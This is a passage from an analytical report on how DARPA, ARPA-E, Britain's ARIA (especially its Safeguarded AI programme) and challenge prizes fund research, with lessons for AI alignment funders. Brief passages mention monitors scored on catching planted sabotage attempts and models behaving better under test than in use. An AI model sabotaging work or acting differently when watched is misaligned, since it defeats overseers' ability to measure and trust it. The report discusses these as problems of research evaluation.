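Directors can also help a project find a new purpose. A Harvard team had a slippery coating inspired by the pitcher plant. The team spent six months exploring uses for it, then agreed with ARPA-E to try it on refrigeration coils, where it helps shed frost. The work led to a start-up, and ARPA-E paid for a third year to test the coating on ships' hulls.

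Directors often leave before their projects end. About 70% of projects had at least one change of director, but the National Academies found no link between such changes and early termination or a project's final rating.

By the 2017 assessment, every GRIDS project had led to a patent, a publication or some engagement with the market. Azoulay and colleagues report that $100 per kilowatt-hour also became the energy industry's usual benchmark. The programme's contribution to cheaper storage is harder to determine, since mass production of lithium-ion batteries has also lowered prices. The National Academies reviewed 63 electricity storage projects from across ARPA-E's programmes. Four companies had a mass-produced product on the market by the end of 2016, but it was unclear whether these were the products ARPA-E had helped to develop.

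### Why the power to stop matters

Suppose a funder pays for ten projects at £3 million each, and each has a 10% chance of success. The funder spends £30 million and can expect one success on average.

Now suppose the funder tests each project after £1 million. The test passes 80% of the projects that would eventually succeed and 30% of those that would fail. The first stage costs £10 million. On average 3.5 projects pass (0.8 of a success and 2.7 failures), and finishing them costs another £7 million. The funder has spent £17 million for 0.8 of a success, or about £21 million per success. With the original £30 million, it could start between 17 and 18 projects and expect 1.4 successes instead of one.

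The general formula is

cost per success = [c₁ + c₂ × (p × s + (1 − p) × f)] ÷ (p × s)

where c₁ is the cost of a project before the test, c₂ the cost of finishing it, and p its chance of success. The test passes a share s of the eventual successes and a share f of the failures. The table shows how much depends on the timing and accuracy of the test.

| Test | Total spending | Expected successes | Cost per success |
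|---|---|---|---|
| None | £30m | 1.0 | £30m |
| After £1m, passes 80% of successes and 30% of failures | £17m | 0.8 | £21m |
| After £2m, with the same accuracy | £23.5m | 0.8 | £29m |
| After £1m, passes 50% of successes and 30% of failures | £16.4m | 0.5 | £33m |

A late test saves almost nothing, and an inaccurate test is worse than none because it stops too many projects that would have worked. If 30% of failures pass, the early test has to pass at least 55% of the eventual successes to be worth using. Even with the good early test, the gain would disappear if the reviews cost more than £7 million across the ten projects.

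The calculation assumes that researchers would propose the same projects with or without a test. But a team that expects a yes-or-no decision after a year has a reason to choose work that will show results by then. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute avoids this pressure by tolerating early failure. Azoulay and colleagues argue that in the ARPA model the manager does much of the exploring instead, by choosing an unusual goal and backing risky projects. The model therefore depends heavily on hiring managers who are willing to explore.

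### How ARPA-E uses this power

*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) used the agency's internal data to study how directors change projects after funding them. Directors often made changes, especially to timelines, and reacted more strongly to poor performance than to good. The National Academies found that at least 45% of projects had a milestone added or removed. Most changes to budgets and timelines gave projects more money or time. The average project started with $2.3 million, then gained $0.2 million and half a year.

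ARPA-E ended 25 of 440 projects early, or about 6%, compared with 65% in the worked example. The same assessment elsewhere lists only 234 completed projects, which would make the rate about 11%. If the funder in the example stopped 6% to 11% of its projects after spending a third of their money, and stopped only projects that would have failed, its cost per success would fall from £30 million to between £28 million and £29 million. Stopping projects at ARPA-E's rate therefore saves little by itself. The threat of termination may still keep teams focused, and redirecting a project may be worth more than ending it.

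It is hard to tell whether directors stopped too few projects. About 39% of projects were in serious trouble, with a red rating in at least one quarter, and most of these continued to the end. A project rated red had a 34% chance of a better rating in the next quarter, and a rule that ended any project after two red quarters would have stopped some that later recovered. But a better rating may not reflect real progress, because the director who gives the rating can also change the milestone.

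Goldstein and Kearney also found that projects whose budget or timeline was cut were less likely to produce early results than others that ended up a similar size. Directors may have cut the weaker projects, or the cuts themselves may have reduced output, since a team that has to finish early may never write its paper or file its patent. An agency could separate the two explanations by letting a random sample of the projects it planned to cut continue as before.

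The power to stop projects can also serve political ends. Many US energy department grants include a clause that lets the government end them for its own convenience. The Federation of American Scientists' *When Ambition Meets Reality* calls this an "easy kill switch" for an administration that wants to cancel particular projects. According to Shah's *What Exactly Does “Rescoping” Mean?*, the department told Congress in April 2026 that it had reviewed 2,271 projects and would keep or modify 1,951. More than 300 earlier terminations remained in force. These figures cover the whole department, but they show why researchers may want an agreement that limits termination to missed technical milestones. Alignment researchers whose results might embarrass a government or an AI company would have even more reason to want one.

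### ARPA-E's results against other energy grants

The energy department also funds research through its Office of Science, which concentrates on basic science, and its Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy, which is more applied. The National Academies compared early results from all three.

| Early result | ARPA-E | Office of Science | Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
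| Awards with at least one publication | 44% | 27% | 18% |
| Awards with at least one patent | 13% | 2% | 5% |
| Funding per patent | $8.2m | $18.1m | $28.4m |

Goldstein and Narayanamurti, in *Simultaneous Pursuit of Discovery and Invention in the US Department of Energy*, analysed nearly 4,000 awards from 2010 to 2015 and found that ARPA-E's were more likely to produce both a paper and a patent. An earlier draft of the paper put the odds at least five times higher. ARPA-E also led the Office of Science in publications, but this was because its awards were larger and longer. After controls for these and other differences, ARPA-E produced as many papers as the Office of Science, which funds basic science, and far more patents.

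This is good evidence that ARPA-E didn't give up early output by taking risks, but it isn't evidence that active management caused the difference, because ARPA-E also chose different technologies, attracted different applicants and selected them differently. A programme on batteries will probably produce more patents than one on fundamental physics, whoever manages it. Azoulay and colleagues think the parts of the model work best together, so a funder who gives managers discretion but no power to redirect projects may do worse. They say nobody has tested this, and suggest varying the length of directors' terms, the frequency of reviews and the duration of projects.

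The National Academies concluded that ARPA-E was "not failing and is not in need of reform", but that it was too early to say whether any of its technologies would transform the energy industry. After only six years, a review could have detected a problem only if the agency was doing very badly.

The evidence also comes from a small group. Azoulay and Fuchs sat on the committee that wrote the assessment, and Goldstein and Kearney were its consultants, so their papers and the assessment don't independently confirm one another.

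The AAU (2025) credits ARPA-E with 167 companies and 1,225 patents from $4.21 billion of funding. The AAU is an association of research universities, which receive some of this money, and its totals don't show what the same amount would have produced as ordinary grants.

### DARPA's successes and failures

DARPA's reputation rests on a few famous technologies, including the internet, GPS and stealth aircraft, and not on the programmes that failed. If each of about 100 managers starts one programme and leaves after three to five years, DARPA starts 20 to 33 programmes a year. A few great successes over several decades might be an excellent record or an ordinary one, depending on how many programmes there were, what they cost and what would have happened without them.

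A few large successes could justify many failures, so a low success rate wouldn't prove that the model is bad. But any case for the model has to count the cost of the failures as well as the value of the successes. When the National Academies asked about measurement, Arati Prabhakar, then DARPA's director, said there were "no viable metrics for judging success" at an agency of this kind. Academic researchers have also had little access to DARPA's internal archives. As of 2018, Azoulay and colleagues knew of only two who had ever been given it.

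The Strategic Computing Initiative was one of DARPA's large disappointments. From 1983 to 1993 the agency spent an extra $1 billion on computer research in the hope of creating machine intelligence, according to a description of Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's *Strategic computing* (2002). It planned to advance chips, computer design and AI software together. *Computer technology*, in Issues in Science and Technology, lists three systems meant to appeal to the armed forces: a robotic vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and battle-management software for the Navy.

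The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes how DARPA's staff chose these systems by judging what the new technology would probably be able to do and what would interest the military services. The vehicle and the pilot's assistant did not succeed. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of the book, calls the overall results mixed and suggests that it was too early for many of the goals. Self-driving cars eventually worked, after DARPA returned to the problem with prize contests in the 2000s. Like many forecasts in Japan's Delphi surveys, the initiative correctly identified what would matter but misjudged the timing.

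The plan's structure probably added to the risk, because an intelligent vehicle needed better hardware, vision software and planning software, and a failure in any of them could hold up the rest. If a system needs five advances and each independently has a 70% chance of arriving on time, the chance of getting all five is 17%. In GRIDS, by contrast, any one of 12 projects could reach the cost target without the others. Even if each had only a 10% chance, independent of the others, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 72%.

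An alignment funder could easily build the riskier kind of programme, in which every part must work. For example, a plan for a safe AI system might need a method for reading a model's goals, a way to correct them and a proof that the correction will last. A portfolio of separate methods for catching the same kind of dangerous behaviour would give the funder several chances to succeed. The more ambitious plan could still be worth funding, but the manager should test the least certain part first, because the rest may be useless without it.

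### Does alignment research fit the model?

Azoulay and colleagues think the DARPA model suits research with a measurable mission, a young technology, and obstacles that keep good ideas from being used. Alignment research meets some of these conditions better than others.

Most AI safety research is young. Many technologies follow an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach their limits. Azoulay and colleagues recommend the DARPA model for the beginning of the curve, when a technology exists but few people have worked on it. Interpretability, scalable oversight and AI control seem to fit this description. Training today's AI systems to follow instructions fits less well, because companies already spend heavily on improving it. A theory of how future systems will form goals may come too early for the DARPA model, since there is no technology yet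 to improve, and Azoulay and colleagues consider the model unsuitable for basic research.

Managers can also easily misjudge where a technology is on its curve. In the mid-1980s, magnetic tape seemed to have stopped improving before it could store information more cheaply than print, but it overtook print in the following decade. A manager who stopped every slow project would have given up on tape.

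Alignment research faces different obstacles to adoption than energy and defence research. New energy technologies need a lot of capital and have to compete with established suppliers, while secrecy rules can prevent a defence firm from selling its invention elsewhere. An AI company that wants a new safety method may only have to change its software. But outside researchers often can't study the internal workings of the most capable models, and companies have little reason to adopt a safeguard that makes a product slower or more expensive. A manager could help by getting a developer to agree in advance to test any method that meets the target. The National Academies criticised an ARPA-E programme on new semiconductors for having too few "catchers", companies able to manufacture the results, and alignment programmes could have the same problem.

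The DARPA model needs a mission with numerical goals and ways to track progress towards them, and this is the requirement that alignment research has most trouble meeting. Azoulay and colleagues doubt that the model would suit the US BRAIN Initiative, because nobody can practically measure how well scientists understand the brain. The goal of making AI systems act as people intend is similarly hard to measure, especially for systems that don't exist yet. Without a measure of progress, a manager has no sound basis for stopping a project.

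One reply is that funders can build the missing benchmarks. For example, a programme could ask teams to detect 80% of the flaws planted in a set of AI models while wrongly flagging no more than 5% of the sound ones. Like the target of $100 per kilowatt-hour, this target would let very different methods compete. Some work on AI control already suits this approach, because a funder can measure the share of planted sabotage attempts that a monitoring system catches at a fixed rate of false alarms.

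However, storage that costs less than $100 per kilowatt-hour is useful in itself, while a method that finds planted flaws is useful only if it also finds real ones. Researchers may get better at spotting the kinds of flaws that testers like to plant. A model may also behave better during a test than in use, which isn't a problem with batteries. In the worked example, a benchmark that passed only half of the methods that would work in practice, and 30% of those that wouldn't, would raise the cost per success to £33 million, so the funder would do better to let every project finish.

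The funder can reduce this risk by keeping the planted flaws secret, paying a separate team to renew them, and checking whether high-scoring methods also find flaws that arose by accident. This work could take up much of a manager's first 18 months, but other funders could use the benchmark too. The benchmark would also need updating as AI models improve, since a better general-purpose model might reach a three-year target without help from the research.

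Even with benchmarks, some research directions will not suit this kind of management. Formal approaches, which Britain's research agency ARIA supports through its Safeguarded AI programme, have a clear test of success once someone has written a specification, because a computer can check the proof. It is much harder to measure whether the specification covers the dangers that matter. For theoretical work without even a partial test, a manager can still bring researchers together and pay for competing ideas, but should be slow to stop a project just because it has missed a milestone.

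## Britain's Safeguarded AI programme as a managed portfolio

The UK Parliament set up the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) to fund high-risk research. Since 2024, ARIA has run Safeguarded AI, a DARPA-style programme on formal approaches to AI safety. The programme has £59 million over four years, according to ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024). Its first director, the software engineer David "davidad" Dalrymple, built it around a single theory of how to make powerful AI safe. Britain's Alignment Project, by contrast, spreads its money over many research directions.

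### The original bet

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) starts from the limits of testing. Evaluators can ask a model a fixed list of questions, or skilled users can try to provoke it into doing something dangerous. Either method may uncover a problem, but finding none gives little assurance about inputs nobody tried. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that would cover every plausible situation.

His plan had three components, which *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a paper he wrote with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, calls a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. For an AI system that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid, the plan would work roughly like this:

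1. Engineers, with help from AI, write a mathematical model of the grid, including how demand varies and how quickly power stations respond.
2. They write a specification of what must not happen, for example that the chance of a blackout must stay below one in 100,000.
3. A powerful AI, kept in isolation, trains a controller for the grid and searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification.
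4. A simple program checks the proof, and the operator uses the controller only if the proof is valid. A cautious backup controller takes over if a safety check fails during operation.

Nobody has to trust the AI that found the proof. One of the kinds of proof on Dalrymple's list, called a supermartingale certificate, shows why. The AI supplies a function V that gives every state of the grid a danger score. The checker confirms that V is never negative, that it is at least 1 in every blackout state, and that its expected value never rises from one moment to the next while the controller is running. It then follows mathematically that

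probability of reaching a blackout ≤ V(starting state)

If V is 0.000005 at the start, the chance of a blackout is at most one in 200,000, which meets the specification. Finding such a function may be very hard, but checking it is much easier.

The guarantee applies only to the model. If the engineers forgot to include tampering with the grid's sensors in the model, the proof can be valid and the grid still unsafe. Dalrymple therefore wanted teams of people to audit the models. He also limited the first applications to systems that scientists already understand, where the main difficulty is the number of interacting parts. This would exclude much of what people use AI for, since nobody has an agreed mathematical model of how a conversation affects someone.

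The plan also depended on companies and governments agreeing to use superhuman AI only inside such safeguards. Dalrymple used a simplified model of their choices to estimate when they might agree. They would have to believe that the research would take less than 15 years and that the safeguarded systems would meanwhile earn more than 5% of what unrestricted AI could. He put current beliefs at 30 years and 3%, and thought a successful programme could move them to 13 years and 6%. The grid controller was meant partly as a demonstration to change these beliefs.

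### How ARIA divided the money

ARIA split the programme into three technical areas, each meant to answer a common objection.

| Area | Objection | Planned funding |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Nobody can write down mathematically what "safe" means in the real world | £3.5m for the first year of theory, £14.2m for software and interfaces, £4.4m for social and legal questions |
| Machine learning | Training an AI that provably meets a specification would not be economically competitive | £1m for up to five teams to write plans, then £18m for one organisation |
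| Applications | Nobody would use such a system when ordinary AI is available | £5.4m for about ten pilots, then £8.4m for two to four full projects |

The figures come from ARIA's calls for proposals, including its *Safeguarded AI* calls of August 2024 for applications and February 2025 for software, and a call for social scientists and lawyers (ARIA, 2024). They add up to about £55 million. Later years of theory work may account for much of the rest, since ARIA lists 22 theory projects under Safeguarded AI, from universities, small companies and independent researchers.

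The parts of Safeguarded AI depended on one another, like those of DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative and unlike those of GRIDS. The software would implement the theory, the machine-learning organisation would use the software, and the applications would use both. Under the schedule in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* call of June 2025, the software teams would finish in August or September 2027, and the applications teams would deliver working products or pilots by the end of that year. The applications teams would have had prototypes before then, but any serious delay could have left them with nothing to deliver. Dalrymple thought success in any one area would be valuable, but he needed all three for what he called a viable path to safe transformative AI.

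The £18 million award was the most concentrated part of the programme. ARIA wanted a single non-profit organisation in Britain to do all the machine-learning work. The organisation needed at least £3.6 million from other funders, and strong security because the same methods could help people misuse AI. Choosing one organisation resembles the Human Brain Project's reliance on one group of leaders, but ARIA was more careful. It paid several teams to spend three and a half months writing plans before it chose anyone, and it warned in its *Safeguarded AI* call of April 2025 that it might fund nobody.

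### The change of November 2025

ARIA funded none of the teams that applied for the £18 million by the deadline of 1 October 2025. Dalrymple describes how the competition ended in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November. Close to the deadline, he told two colleagues that he would more likely than not reject every team. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple and the chief executive, Ilan Gur, agreed.

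His reason was that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general-purpose models would soon have many of the abilities the new organisation was supposed to develop. The work could still have succeeded, but it would have added little. ARIA had anticipated this possibility, as its call asked applicants to predict how much of their progress would come from general improvements in AI.

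Like the Japanese experts on livestock cloning, Dalrymple had expected an advance to come later than it did. It is hard to tell how wrong he was, because he cites measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, but gives no figure for his own earlier forecast. A funder making this kind of bet could write down at the start what it expects AI models to be able to do each year and which results would make it stop.

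A political assumption also failed. Ammann writes in the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that international agreement on gatekeepers, ARIA's name for these safeguards, has become less likely to come in time. ARIA's web page for the programme, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, adds that AI progress has disproved the hypothesis that dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available. This may be the more serious problem for the original plan, because a safe way to use powerful AI offers limited protection if other people can easily get the same abilities without the safeguards. Ammann's plan puts more weight on making society better able to withstand misuse of AI by others.

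### From electricity grids to cybersecurity

ARIA moved the £18 million into tools that would let large numbers of AI agents write and check proofs. It also cancelled the second round of applications, which would have produced working systems for uses such as power grids and clinical trials. The existing pilots were meant to prepare for that round. ARIA let them finish, with possible extensions for a few. In one pilot, the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work.

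The applications area now starts with cybersecurity. ARIA has offered £20 million for teams that build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. It expects to fund three to six teams, at about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each. They will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate "red team" will attack what they build.

In 2024 ARIA had left verified software out of its call for applications because AI researchers already considered it possible and valuable. By that standard the new focus is less adventurous, although ARIA had promised a separate call open to such work. Dalrymple defends the focus by arguing that AI is making sophisticated cyberattacks available to more people, and that results come faster in software than in physical infrastructure.

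There is also a precedent in DARPA's HACMS programme, where researchers used mathematical proof to protect military systems against hackers. Ammann reports that verified components, such as the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system), withstood sustained attacks by red teams on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. But the effort of writing proofs scaled poorly with the size of the software, which is the problem ARIA hopes AI will solve. HACMS is good evidence that proofs can make conventional software more secure, but it isn't evidence that anyone can prove an AI system safe. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026, so the agency isn't a neutral judge of how far the precedent applies.

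Safeguarded AI's leadership also changed. Dalrymple became its technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had worked on it since before the launch, took over as director. This preserved the team's knowledge, but it also meant that nobody new to the programme reassessed the bet.

Ammann reported in May 2026 that all the money for tools had been allocated. The first round of the cybersecurity call closed in July, but ARIA's current funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, still lists the announcement of its winners as upcoming. Applications are now rolling, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives 31 October 2026 as a recent cutoff. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

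The published sums add up to more than the programme's total, which is still £59 million. The £20 million for cybersecurity, the £18 million moved into tools and the earlier budgets for everything ARIA did not cancel come to more than £66 million. ARIA may not have spent some of the earlier money, or the £18 million and the £20 million may overlap.

### What the quick correction shows

A few conversations were enough to stop an award worth about 30% of the programme. An ordinary review panel would probably have recommended the best proposal even if the area no longer needed the money.

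The correction was also cheap, because ARIA had not yet signed a contract for the £18 million. It had spent up to £1 million on plans, about 6% of the award. Applicants bore some of the burden too, since a full proposal could run to 50 pages and needed promises of money from other funders. Closing a new organisation that had already hired its staff would have been much harder. Paying for plans first therefore probably mattered as much as the director's authority.

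ARIA does stop research already under way. Gur told MPs that the director of its computing programme had found within six months that two of his projects were not what he had expected, and had moved to shut them down (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency*, 2025). The Safeguarded AI software teams also face a go/no-go decision after their first year.

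However, a director who can change a programme's goals can also make it very hard for the programme to fail. In 2024 the machine learning goal was to produce a controller for a complex system that had proven safety limits and outperformed uncertified alternatives, at least in simulation. The applications goal was for some organisation to be using such a system. ARIA has cancelled the work that would have tested whether the programme could meet either goal. Under the revised plan, the programme can succeed in the narrow sense by producing "credible proof points" for AI-assisted verification, even if it never shows that the original idea works.

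Nobody has yet tested the original bet that engineers can model a power grid well enough for a proof about the model to protect the real grid. ARIA could test it by developing one of the old pilots into a working system. It had planned to spend £8.4 million on two to four pilots, or about £2 million to £4 million each. Ammann is considering another applications call in 2027.

### Do AI-written proofs help the case for public funding?

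*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, October 2026) reports that Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, used Anthropic's Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The proofs covered the compiled code, which is what a computer runs. Smith notes that this kind of verification had been too expensive for almost everyone.

The result supports an important part of Dalrymple's theory, that AI could do the hard work of finding proofs while a simple program checks them. It also makes the November 2025 decision look sensible, because a company's general-purpose model did this work without the dedicated organisation that ARIA had planned to fund.

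It is much weaker evidence about the world model. ARIA explained in its 2024 call that verified software needs only a simplified version of the method, because the specification already contains the necessary world model. A proof about a software library doesn't have to describe the weather, electricity demand or the behaviour of grid operators. Those are the hardest things to model correctly, and making proofs easier to produce doesn't make these models easier to check.

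The case for paying people to write proofs about software is now weaker. ARIA left machine learning because it expected companies to develop the necessary abilities anyway. It then moved towards verified software, and within a year a company had verified 123 libraries. The cybersecurity teams may still add something, particularly if their software survives the red team's attacks and people adopt it. But ARIA should ask them, as it asked the machine-learning applicants, how much of the progress would happen without them. With eight-week cycles, it could act on the answer quickly.

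Public money has a clearer purpose when it funds work on deciding what to prove. Ammann argues that as proofs become cheaper and longer, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions behind them, which people need to be able to understand and audit. Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable and give the people affected a say. AI companies have less reason to pay for this work, and they might prefer specifications that their products already meet. ARIA originally planned to spend £4.4 million on the social and legal side, less than a quarter of what it set aside for machine learning.

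The new tools could also speed up AI development. Dalrymple expects AI companies to use them as training tasks to improve their next models' formal reasoning. He calls this a "win-win", because better models would make the tools more useful, and a proof checker is harder to cheat than an ordinary software test. He may be right, but part of a safety budget would go towards making AI more capable, as with the European Innovation Council's call on trustworthy reasoning.

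### Who checks ARIA

ARIA needs less outside approval than most public funders. It is exempt from freedom of information law, and its founding legislation lets it avoid ministerial review for its first ten years. It started in January 2023 with £800 million for five years, and the government has since promised £1.2 billion over the next four years, according to *Amid funding discord* (Grove, 2026).

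George Freeman, a former science minister who supported ARIA's creation, told Grove that the agency must answer to ministers and Parliament for its strategy, criteria and performance. He wants its chair and board to explain their decisions to parliamentary committees, without ministers controlling those decisions. Gur and the chair, Matt Clifford, had given evidence to the science committee five months earlier, so the disagreement is mainly about whether they should have to do so.

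Terence Kealey, a former vice-chancellor of the University of Buckingham, has the more basic objection that politicians accepted DARPA's reputation without much scrutiny and created ARIA without even attempting a cost-benefit model. He also worries that ARIA's grants to companies replace money they would have spent anyway. The cancelled award counts in ARIA's favour, since the agency withdrew when it expected private work to make its own work unnecessary. The cybersecurity call is more vulnerable to this criticism.

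ARIA replies that it is the most transparent research funder in Britain. Gur told MPs that the exemption from freedom of information law was not a mandate to work in secret, and that directors publish their plans and invite comments before launching a programme. In response to comments on the first version of the Safeguarded AI plan, Dalrymple brought the applications pilots forward so that users' needs could shape the tools. The agency has also left the original plan online, so anyone can compare it with the new one.

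ARIA's formal reporting is less informative. Its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) lists "pivoting elements of our Safeguarded AI programme" among the year's highlights, which understates the cancellation of the programme's largest award. ARIA has also introduced interim measures of success, which cover new research communities, new technical capabilities and flows of capital. It told Grove that it had already helped create 15 companies and that nine others had opened a UK headquarters after working with it, but these figures don't measure whether its research has made AI safer.

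ARIA already has a better arrangement for its research on cooling the climate. A committee of outside experts can see all the project information and raise concerns publicly at any time without permission, but it can't veto decisions. A similar committee for Safeguarded AI could judge the programme's 2027 results against both its 2024 claims and its revised goals, while leaving the director free to change course.

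## How challenge prizes select research, and what they have produced

ARIA had to judge in advance whether any team competing for its £18 million would add enough to be worth paying, whereas the sponsor of a challenge prize can wait for results before it pays. The sponsor announces a goal, a test and a reward, and competitors choose their own methods and fund their own work until one of them passes the test. The sponsor still picks the research area by choosing the problem, but it doesn't have to pick projects or people.

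A prize funder also doesn't have to predict a project's value from a proposal. In the formula for the gain from selection, r becomes the correlation between the test result and the value of the work. This correlation will probably be higher for batteries than for alignment methods, as with the milestones in a managed portfolio.

### When it pays to enter

A team that wants at least to break even should enter if

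chance of winning × prize + side benefits > cost of entering

The side benefits might be publicity, new customers or skills that the team can use elsewhere.

Suppose ten teams would each spend £3 million, and each has an independent 10% chance of meeting the goal. If several succeed, the sponsor pays only the first to finish. The chance that at least one team succeeds is 65%, so each team has a 6.5% chance of winning. The table shows how large the prize must be for all ten to break even.

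| Side benefits for each team | Smallest prize | Sponsor's expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| None | £46m | £30m |
| £1m | £31m | £20m |
| £2m | £15m | £10m |

If teams gain nothing from competing except a chance at the prize, the sponsor can expect to pay £30 million, the same as ten grants would have cost. But if every team fails, the teams lose the money instead of the sponsor. Most would want a prize of more than £46 million to take that risk, so a prize saves the sponsor money only if competitors have other reasons to enter or overestimate their chances.

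Some teams competing for prizes spend more than they can expect to win. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, report that 26 teams together spent more than $100 million competing for a $10 million prize for private spaceflight. The average team therefore spent at least $3.8 million, while its expected winnings were about $385,000 if all teams had equal chances.

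Prizes pay out after the work is done, so a small research group without savings or investors may be unable to enter. Grants are better for such groups, although a prize is open to people no reviewer would have funded. Nobody coordinates the entrants, whereas a programme manager could pay for ten different methods. If all ten teams in the example chose the same method, and it worked for all of them or none, the chance of any success would fall from 65% to 10%.

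Competitors also have to trust the sponsor. In 1714 the British government offered £20,000 for a way to measure longitude at sea. John Harrison solved the problem in the 1750s, but a bitter dispute over the conditions delayed part of his payment until 1773.

### A century of farm machinery

The most detailed evidence on whether prizes cause invention comes from the Royal Agricultural Society of England. Between 1839 and 1939, 15,032 inventions competed at its annual shows, and the Society made 1,986 awards. It announced most prizes a year ahead, and its engineers tested the machines, for example by harvesting crops on a working farm. In 1877 the judges withheld a gold medal for machines that bound sheaves of corn because no entry worked well enough, then awarded it the next year to an improved machine from the American manufacturer Cyrus McCormick.

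Brunt and colleagues divided the inventions into 12 kinds and, for each kind, compared years when the Society offered more with years when it offered less. Doubling the prize money raised the number of entries by about 7%, and adding one medal raised it by about 12%. Doubling the number of money prizes while keeping their average value the same raised it by 23%, but making each prize larger did not attract more entries. A typical prize was worth about a third of the price of one machine, and its main value was as an advertisement to farmers.

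The effect on invention is less certain. Brunt and colleagues found no statistically significant link between prizes and patents over the whole century. They found one only for 1856 to 1872, when the Society rotated its prizes among three groups of machinery on a fixed three-year cycle. Those years provide the best test, because the Society could not aim its prizes at machines that were already improving quickly. One additional medal was associated with 8% more patents, and with 18% more of the patents that owners later paid £50 to renew. Doubling the prize money was associated with an increase of less than 1%. Some of these estimates weakened when Brunt and colleagues considered medals and money together. Inventors may also have taken out patents just to protect machines they were about to show in public.

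The prizes may also have drawn inventors away from other machines. In the 2011 working paper, Brunt and colleagues concluded that this could not explain the increase in patents. In the published article, *Inducement prizes and innovation* (2012), they accepted that it explained part of the increase.

*Prestige and Profit*, a study of several thousand prizes offered by the Royal Society of Arts between 1750 and 1850, is less encouraging. Inventors typically patented commercially valuable inventions instead of seeking prizes for them. The Royal Society of Arts at first refused to reward patented inventions, whereas the agricultural society let inventors have both a patent and a medal. Prizes seem to work better alongside other rewards than in place of them.

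Testing was also expensive. The agricultural society's trials cost about £2,000 a year in 1878. It was then offering five to ten awards a year, and the average prize was about £50, so the trials probably cost several times as much as the prizes. A funder planning an AI safety prize should budget for the test first.

### Driverless cars and a test for infections

With its Grand Challenges, DARPA returned to the problem of building driverless vehicles, which its Strategic Computing Initiative had failed to solve. In March 2004 the agency offered $1 million for the fastest driverless vehicle on a route of about 140 miles through the Mojave Desert. No vehicle got further than eight miles. DARPA kept the money and offered $2 million the next year, when five vehicles completed a desert course and a team from Stanford University won. In 2007 six vehicles finished a third contest, held on mock city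 streets, and Carnegie Mellon University took the $2 million first prize. Google hired people from both winning teams when it started work on driverless cars in 2009.

The vehicles improved greatly between 2004 and 2005, and the contests brought together many of the people who later built the industry. But computers and sensors had become much better since the 1980s, and nobody can say how soon the same engineers would have succeeded with grants. Finishing the course was also far from proving that a car was safe. Companies needed more than another decade of work before they could carry passengers on public roads without a driver.

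The modern Longitude Prize took longer and had a less spectacular result. The British innovation charity Nesta launched it in 2014 to find a quick test to help doctors choose the right antibiotic. More than 250 teams competed, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Rapid UTI test wins £8m Longitude Prize on Antimicrobial Resistance*. The Swedish company Sysmex Astrego won the £8 million prize in June 2024. Challenge Works' *From 3 days to 45 minutes* (2024) reports that the winning test detects a urinary tract infection in 15 minutes and identifies an effective antibiotic in 45. Doctors usually wait two to three days for that information.

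Under the entry condition, the prize money alone cannot have attracted many of these teams. A 1-in-250 chance of £8 million is worth £32,000, or about £20,000 when discounted over ten years at 5% a year. Developing a medical test costs far more than that, so most teams must have been hoping to sell one. Nesta credits the prize with the "pull" that innovators needed and says many of the other entries are close to market. But Nesta had no comparison group, and doctors would have wanted a faster test anyway. Prizes for finished products also often depend on early science that someone else paid for, and the winning test grew out of university research (Uppsala University, *Innovation in rapid bacterial diagnostics wins international prize*, 2024).

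### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge is the closest of these contests to AI safety. From 2023 to 2025, teams built automated systems that used AI to find and repair security flaws in open-source software. DARPA planted flaws in real programs, so it knew which ones the systems should find. It scored the systems with a public algorithm. DARPA (2024) put the total prize money at $29.5 million.

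Cybersecurity Dive reports that 42 teams took part in the 2024 semifinal and seven went on to the final. The table combines the semifinal results with those in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

| Result | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Planted flaws repaired | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
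| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

The real flaws are the best evidence that the systems could do more than pass DARPA's test, because nobody had planted these flaws and software maintainers could confirm them. Team Atlanta, a group from American and South Korean universities and Samsung, won $4 million. The next two teams won $3 million and $1.5 million.

It is harder to know how much of the improvement came from the contest, because general AI models also got better at programming that year, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave every finalist $50,000 of credit to use their models in the final. The average cost of $152 per successful task is based on $359,000 of computing and model use in the final, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, and leaves out the cost of building the systems.

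DARPA avoided several of the usual problems with prizes. It paid finalists before the end, which helped teams that could not have financed themselves. NYU Tandon's *Alum-run cybersecurity company Trail of Bits wins big* reports that the security company, which came second, got $2 million after the semifinal to develop its system for another year. This was closer to a grant with a milestone than to a pure prize. DARPA also required the finalists to release their systems as open source, which mattered because no single system found everything. Trail of Bits found 28 flaws, while the seven teams together found 54 planted ones and 18 real ones. After the final, DARPA and a partner agency added $1.4 million for teams that got their systems working in important real software.

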